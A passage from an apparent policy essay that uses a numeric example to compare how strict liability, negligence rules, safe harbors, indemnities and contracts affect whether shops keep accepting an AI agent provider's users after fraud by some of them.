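Suppose the 40 shops received 400,000 visits from the provider's agents during those ten days and would refuse any provider whose abuse share exceeded 1 in 2,500. The 200 fraudulent orders make the share 1 in 2,000, so the shops would refuse the provider. If the provider had enforced the limit of five orders a day, there would have been 50 fraudulent orders, or 1 in 8,000 visits. If it had acted on the email within a day, there would have been 80, or 1 in 5,000. With either precaution, the shops would still have accepted the provider's honest users, so a negligence rule or safe harbor protects the users' shared reputation if it leads the provider to take such precautions.

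Strict liability can protect customers' access to websites even when it doesn't prevent the fraud. A shop that gets its $50 back within a week has little reason to refuse the provider's next customer, while a shop that has to sue may wait years and will probably refuse the provider's customers in the meantime. The average shop in the example lost $250, which wouldn't pay a lawyer for long, so most would never sue. Knowing this, the provider would spend less on prevention. A cheap way to make small claims may therefore matter more than the choice between strict liability and negligence.

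An indemnity from users requires customers to reimburse the provider, but it affects the provider's reputation only if it makes business customers more careful. The EU directive compensates injured people but gives shops no reason to trust anyone's agents. Contracts with shops can keep a provider's agents welcome there, but its users would still face refusals elsewhere.

When a site enforces its terms against a whole provider, as Amazon did with Muse, it works against shared reputation. Muse's users lose access however well they behave, so Meta gains nothing at Amazon by catching the few who commit fraud.
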